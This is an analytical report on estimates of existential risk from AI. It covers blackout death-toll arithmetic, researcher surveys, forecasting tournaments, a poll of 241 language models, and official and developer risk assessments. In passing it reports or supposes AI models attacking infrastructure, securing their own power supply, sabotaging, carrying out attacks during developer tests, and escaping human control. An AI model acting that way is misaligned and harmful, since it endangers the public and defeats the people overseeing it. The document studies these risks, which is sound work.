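Apply both death rates to a blackout that affects 100 million people, the number in GovAI's scenario:

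Maria: 2,975 / 3.3 million ≈ 0.09%, or about 90,000 deaths

The 90% claim: 0.9 × 100 million = 90 million deaths

The second result is a thousand times the first. The lower estimates for Maria would give about 35,000 deaths, and New York's death rate in the 2003 blackout would give about 1,100. The blackout GovAI describes lasts roughly a week, much longer than New York's but much shorter than Puerto Rico's, so 90,000 deaths may well be too high.

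The death rate after Hurricane Maria could be too high or too low a guide to a larger blackout. It could be too high because the hurricane also wrecked homes and roads, so some of the deaths would have happened even with power. It could be too low because Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, which had about 100 people for every person on the island. If 100 million Americans lost power, there would be fewer than three others to help each of them. People could also fly from Puerto Rico to places where everything worked, which would be much harder for a third of the country.

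Multiplying Maria's rate also assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the number of people affected. That might hold while the main danger is a lack of medical care. Once water or food ran out across a large region, healthy people would begin to die too, and the rate could rise very steeply. The 90% claim assumes that this has already happened, with no power for a year and no effective help. An estimate for a blackout affecting 100 million people would need to include assumptions about how long it lasted and when relief arrived. Depending on those assumptions, it could fall almost anywhere between the two results.

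### From one country to the whole world

Even 90 million deaths in one country would leave more than eight billion people alive. To threaten humanity, a collapse would have to spread to separate grids, outlast attempts at repair and leave no region able to help the others.

Cascading failures rarely cross between independent grids, so an attacker would have to bring down each one separately. Even if AI made these attacks easier to coordinate, partial success would not be enough to end humanity, because a single industrial region that kept its power could make spare parts, refine fuel and send engineers to its neighbours.

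For a worldwide blackout to last for years, repairs would also have to fail almost everywhere. This could most plausibly happen if attackers destroyed large transformers on every continent, because the factories that build replacements might then have no electricity. Such an attack would require physical damage at thousands of sites, whereas the known cyberattacks on grids caused outages that lasted hours.

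An AI that ran the attack itself would shut down its own computers once their generators ran out of fuel, much as in RAND's pandemic scenario. People would then be free to rebuild, unless the AI had secured its own power supply or had already done irreparable damage.

A blackout would also affect some people much less. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity now, and many of them grow their own food. They would lose imported fertiliser, medicines and food aid, but they could still farm.

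### Food and recovery without industry

In "The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture" (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of infrastructure would affect harvests. They used a statistical model of how maize, rice, soya and wheat yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. In the model, global yields fell by about 35% to 48%, depending on the crop, once farmers had used up their stocks of these inputs. Yields fell most in heavily industrialised farming regions and much less in most African countries.

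A loss of that size would cause a famine if food were used as it is today, but more than half of the harvest would remain. Mike Berners-Lee and colleagues calculated in 2018 that the world's crops supply about 5,900 kilocalories per person per day before losses and animal feed. Half of that is nearly 3,000, more than most people need. Farmers would have to harvest the crops without fuel, and governments would have to divert grain from animals to people and move it without modern transport. If they failed, hundreds of millions or even billions of people might starve, but survivors in regions with a surplus would still have food.

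In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued that a collapse that killed most of humanity would be very unlikely to lead directly to extinction, partly because the survivors could live on remaining stocks while they learned to farm, and partly because they would be spread over many places with different conditions. Her argument gets stronger as the number of survivors falls, since the same stocks last a smaller population longer, provided that fire, spoilage and fighting do not destroy them. It is weaker for a pandemic, which could keep spreading among the survivors, than for a blackout, which would not go on killing people who had learned to live without power.

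It is harder to say whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society. They would start with libraries, scrap metal and surviving machines, which the first industrial societies did not have. But in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal, so a second industrialisation might lack the accessible fuel that the first had. A coal shortage could delay recovery by centuries, but it would make the collapse an existential catastrophe only if it prevented recovery permanently. Survivors could still get energy from wood, rivers and wind.

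## Probability estimates and official risk assessments

Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe range from far below 1% to near certainty. People who seem to disagree about the danger have often answered different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The group's main question on extreme risk, which sets no deadline, is how likely it is that future progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

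Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

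The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%. In 2023, fewer than half of the researchers who answered the main question gave 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did across three versions of the question. This small shift doubled the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only two percentage points.

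A 10% response rate could bias the results, because worried researchers may be more likely to reply. AI Impacts has tried to limit this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in its invitations. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts drew its list of invitees from venues where those companies now publish less. Participants also answered before the incidents of 2026.

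### Forecasters and their track record

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments, revised their forecasts and competed for prizes. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction by 2030, the figures were 0.02% and 0.0001% (one in a million). The tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

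Participants also forecast a lesser outcome, in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. The experts' median was 12% by 2100 and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe would be to leave almost nobody alive:

AI experts: 3 / 12 = 25%

Superforecasters: 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%

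For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figures give only about 2%. The two groups therefore differ much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about how it would end. Both also think that an AI catastrophe would be much harder to survive than a nuclear war, even though some participants raised the same objection as RAND, that millions of people live in remote places. (The ratios are approximate because they combine medians, and because a slow extinction might never kill a tenth of humanity within five years.)

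Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so for the later dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction, 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have predicted one another's forecasts well because they already knew one another's views.

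The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower risk estimate because of their better forecasting record. Both groups also thought extinction more likely if AI advanced faster. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AI that could replace human labour arrived by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%.

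The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, and its latest results on extreme risk, from May and June 2026, appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figure is 2%.

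The panel considered a much smaller disaster more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. GovAI used the same $100 billion figure for its week-long blackout, but a single train crash could kill 50 people, so the 62% can't be used as an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic grid failure.

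Press reports can make expert risk estimates sound worse than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, assuming nobody took further measures against them. The "severe" band of the rating scale went up to one million deaths and $10 billion in losses. If exceeding either limit was enough, a costly cyberattack could have counted as catastrophic without killing anyone. Some of the risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice.

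### What 241 language models answered

On 6 November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk put AI Impacts' main question to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

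The models' agreement looks like strong confirmation, but they are not independent witnesses. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A standard formula shows how little many similar answers may add. If the errors of n respondents have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as informative as that of

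n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent respondents. With 241 models and an invented correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about two. If the models shared a bias, asking more of them would not remove it.

Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. This could mean that more capable models estimate a higher risk, but price is an imperfect measure of capability. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates. To test whether models are repeating what people have written, Kauk suggests training a model without published estimates and checking whether it still answers about 10%.

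The main results show how many different things "10%" can describe:

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
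| Panel of experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel of experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |

### What a number means without a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in similar past cases. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days she gave that forecast. Human extinction has no past cases, so it has no base rate, and estimates of its probability can't be checked this way. Such an estimate is the speaker's degree of belief, roughly the odds at which they would consider a bet fair.

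Such a number still has to obey the rules of probability. The chance of extinction alone cannot exceed the chance of extinction or disempowerment, and a longer period cannot carry less risk than a shorter one within it. The period also changes what the number implies. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, and if that rate continued for a century, the total would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

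His estimate is therefore considerably more pessimistic than the researchers' median, although both are 10%.

People often quote someone's p(doom) without giving the time period or even the outcome. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines the term as the probability that AI causes human extinction, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people also use "doom" for permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. The same review lists Paul Christiano's 46% among estimates of extinction risk. In his 2023 post "My views on 'doom'", however, Christiano gave 46% as the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%, and even that outcome would leave survivors.

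Shendruk's article contains a similar slip. She restates Hubinger's ten-year estimate as the chance of destruction by 2030, which cuts the period by more than half.

Two of the highest recent estimates are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down. Someone who expected regulation could accept Williams's figure and still put the overall risk far below Irving's.

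### Wording, selection and averages

In 2023 AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of its question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or disempowerment. The general version produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and it produced a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Consistent answers to this version would have been no higher, because the general version already includes that cause. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A third version added a 100-year limit to the general question, and it produced the same median of 5% but a lower mean of 14.4%.

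All three versions combined extinction with disempowerment, so none shows how much of the risk the researchers attributed to extinction. A person who assigned 9% to disempowerment and 1% to extinction would answer 10%, and so would a person who assigned 1% to disempowerment and 9% to extinction.

Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 survey saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question asked about machines taking over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The organisers say they do not know why the gap is so large.

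Reports can also misstate the question that forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute published an average forecast of 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, as discussed in a comment thread under its *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that a rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. The institute corrected its report after a reader complained.

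The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, whose average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are not typical, and the organisers had also altered the question, which came from AI Impacts, and offered ranges to choose from.

Even when a survey is limited to academics, averaging the estimates leaves out respondents who decline to give one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and some said that too little was known for any estimate.

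The mean is higher than the median in the researchers' surveys because answers cannot fall below 0% but can be far above the median. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 19.6%, mostly because of the 70% answer. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

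The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field and hardly changes if a few people give careless or extreme answers. The mean is more relevant to someone who thinks any of the researchers might be right and wants to take all their views into account. Writers can therefore alarm readers with the mean or reassure them with the median without misstating the survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes the 14.4% mean as a risk of extinction, and leaves out both the 5% median and the fact that the question included disempowerment.

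### Whether governments should use the numbers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* defends using subjective estimates to help set priorities, since nobody has an objective probability. A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and its budget implies a view of the danger. Even a very low estimate can justify action when the stakes are this high. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the expected number of deaths among today's 8.2 billion people is about 31 million.

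The tournament provides some support for this argument. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk from AI differed eightfold. One reader of Hanania's article similarly argues that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because either is far too high.

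That argument is persuasive for cheap precautions, such as better tests or secure data centres, but less so for a long halt to AI development, which might delay medicines and other benefits for billions of people. A government considering a halt would care a great deal whether the risk was closer to 0.4% or 20%, and the estimates cannot establish this.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on these estimates in their July 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no suitable past events and no such theory, which leaves only judgement, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses those people have no reason to accept. Shendruk similarly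 objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it.

The lack of data is a good reason not to write a particular probability into law. It does not show that the risk is small, because it limits sceptics' estimates as much as anyone else's. Governments also prepare for wars and new diseases without reliable probabilities for them.

Forecasts may also take future policy into account. Another reader of Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their estimates are low partly because they expect regulation, which makes those estimates a weak argument against it. Williams avoided this problem by stating his condition.

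Comparisons within one group's answers are probably more useful than the answers themselves. The 2026 panel's figures of 2% and 10% could both be badly wrong, but the experts consistently judged rapid progress to be more dangerous, partly because it would leave society less time to adapt. That judgment supports measures to gain time, but it does not establish how much delay is justified. Researchers in the 2024 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower development would be better. As Portfolio reports, 34% would have been most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current speed.

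### Why informed people disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find the sources of disagreement. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do now and on the unacceptability of extinction, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

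The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and they often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. But a more direct experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues say of this work that months of effort produced little convergence.

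If the disagreement is mostly about forecasts and causes, evidence should eventually reduce it. It does so slowly because few events distinguish the two views. Suppose a pessimist gives extinction a 70% chance within three years and a sceptic gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the sceptic had given that outcome a 99% chance and the pessimist 30%, so survival favours the sceptic by a factor of 3.3. If the pessimist had said 10% within ten years, the factor would be only

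0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

A decade without a catastrophe would give almost no reason to prefer the sceptic's estimate to Hubinger's, and if humanity did go extinct, no one would be left to record it. Testing the intermediate steps towards a catastrophe would show much sooner which estimate is better supported.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Sceptics often say that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that nobody has shown a credible route to extinction. People who are worried answer that companies should have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. Both positions can be right, because the first is about what to believe and the second is about what to permit. An engineer can ask for proof that a new bridge will stand without predicting that it will fall. It is a mistake, however, to treat a lack of proof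 that AI is dangerous as proof that it is safe, or the reverse.

### Marketing and complacency

Each side also attributes the other's view to its motives. AI companies are often accused of issuing warnings as marketing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. She was speaking in a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former staff of AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that its sample is not representative.

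A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but to show that the motive explains the claim, critics need evidence that would look different if the speaker were sincere. If the warnings were only marketing, executives should sound more alarmed in public than in private. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon reports the opposite, saying that many of them "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear to colleagues. This is one man's testimony about private conversations.

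If the warnings were only marketing, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried, and the evidence for this is mixed. The superforecasters gave far lower estimates than the AI experts, but a survey that under-represents the leading companies still produced a median estimate of 10%. Some of the people giving warnings have also given up their jobs. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking are used to argue that AI is dangerous. He left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and says that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Marketing may explain the tone or timing of some warnings, but it does not explain why so many people outside the companies share the concern.

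The superforecasters in the tournament spent months on the question and the sceptics in the later experiment spent weeks, and most still put the risk below 1%. This counts against the matching accusation that sceptics are complacent, because careful study should change the minds of people who have not thought about the arguments or would rather not believe them. Complacent people should also be worse at predicting progress in AI. The superforecasters underestimated it, but so did the experts, who were more worried about extinction.

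Sceptics can have interests too. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if people think the danger is imaginary, just as one that wants to appear powerful may benefit from warnings. But self-interest doesn't explain the views of people on either side who have examined the evidence and have little to gain.

### What official assessments leave unquantified

In 2022, the US Congress required the government by law to assess risks that could set back or end civilisation, and RAND did the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) considers AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and telescope surveys. AI has no such record, and the assessment judges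 its risk qualitatively, including how it might make some of the other disasters more likely. Peer reviewers of RAND's reports can find weak reasoning, but they cannot test a forecast against events that have not yet happened.

The government needed this assessment to compare hazards that would call for preparation even if most people survived them, while RAND's later study examined extinction. AI could rank high in such a comparison even if extinction were unlikely. RAND found no conclusive route to extinction, but lesser disasters could still be likely.

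The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives no probability for loss of control. It reports measurements where they exist, such as the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and describes the disagreement where they do not. Its advisory panel commented on drafts, but much of the evidence comes from AI companies. The report finds that current systems lack the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control. That finding shows no sign of exaggeration, though a sceptic could count it against the report that its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has often warned of extinction.

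Developers' ratings are even narrower. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra does not measure how likely anyone is to use the model to attack a power grid or how much damage an attack would cause. Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5 on chemical and biological weapons also concerns one model and one type of harm. The attacks during Anthropic's tests showed that a model can stay below every threshold and still cause an accident that the thresholds do not cover.

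The developers choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Outsiders check some of this work. AISI tests certain models, for example, and METR reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be "very low, but not completely negligible". METR could question the reasoning but relied on Anthropic for much of the information. A company can also misread the evidence it publishes, as Anthropic did when it gave an explanation for the attacks by its models that it later withdrew.

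Low ratings for current models do not contradict high estimates for the future, such as Hubinger's. The official assessments mostly describe systems that exist, or possible harms without a probability, whereas the warnings of September 2026 are mostly about systems that nobody has built. Once the outcomes and periods are lined up, the remaining disagreements are narrower:

| Public claim or estimate | Closest formal analysis | Outcome each measures | Assumption on which they part |
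|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years | Persuasion tournament: 1.1% (AI experts) or 0.03% (superforecasters) by 2050 | Death of everyone; fewer than 5,000 people left | How soon superintelligence arrives and whether developers can align it |
| Coxon: developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | RAND's extinction study: no conclusive route found, pandemic not ruled out | Human extinction in both | Whether AI could soon operate without people, or find means that nobody can list |
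| AI researchers: median of 10% | Carlsmith's six premises: about 5% in 2021, later more than 10% | Extinction or disempowerment at any time; disempowerment by 2070 | Whether people would stop power-seeking systems after early failures |
| Christiano: "meaningful risk" very soon | *International AI Safety Report 2026*: current systems lack the capabilities | Irreversible loss of control; loss of control that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse | How quickly new systems will acquire those capabilities |
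| Amodei: a swarm might be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | Forecasting Research Institute panel: 62% for a major harm event by 2050 | Damage of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars; 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Whether recent progress justifies a forecast in months |
| Stuhlmüller: attacks on power, banking, internet or water are plausible within a year | GovAI's grid scenario: no probability given | Disruption of unstated size; 100 million people without power for about a week | Whether AI can coordinate attacks on many sites and prevent repairs |
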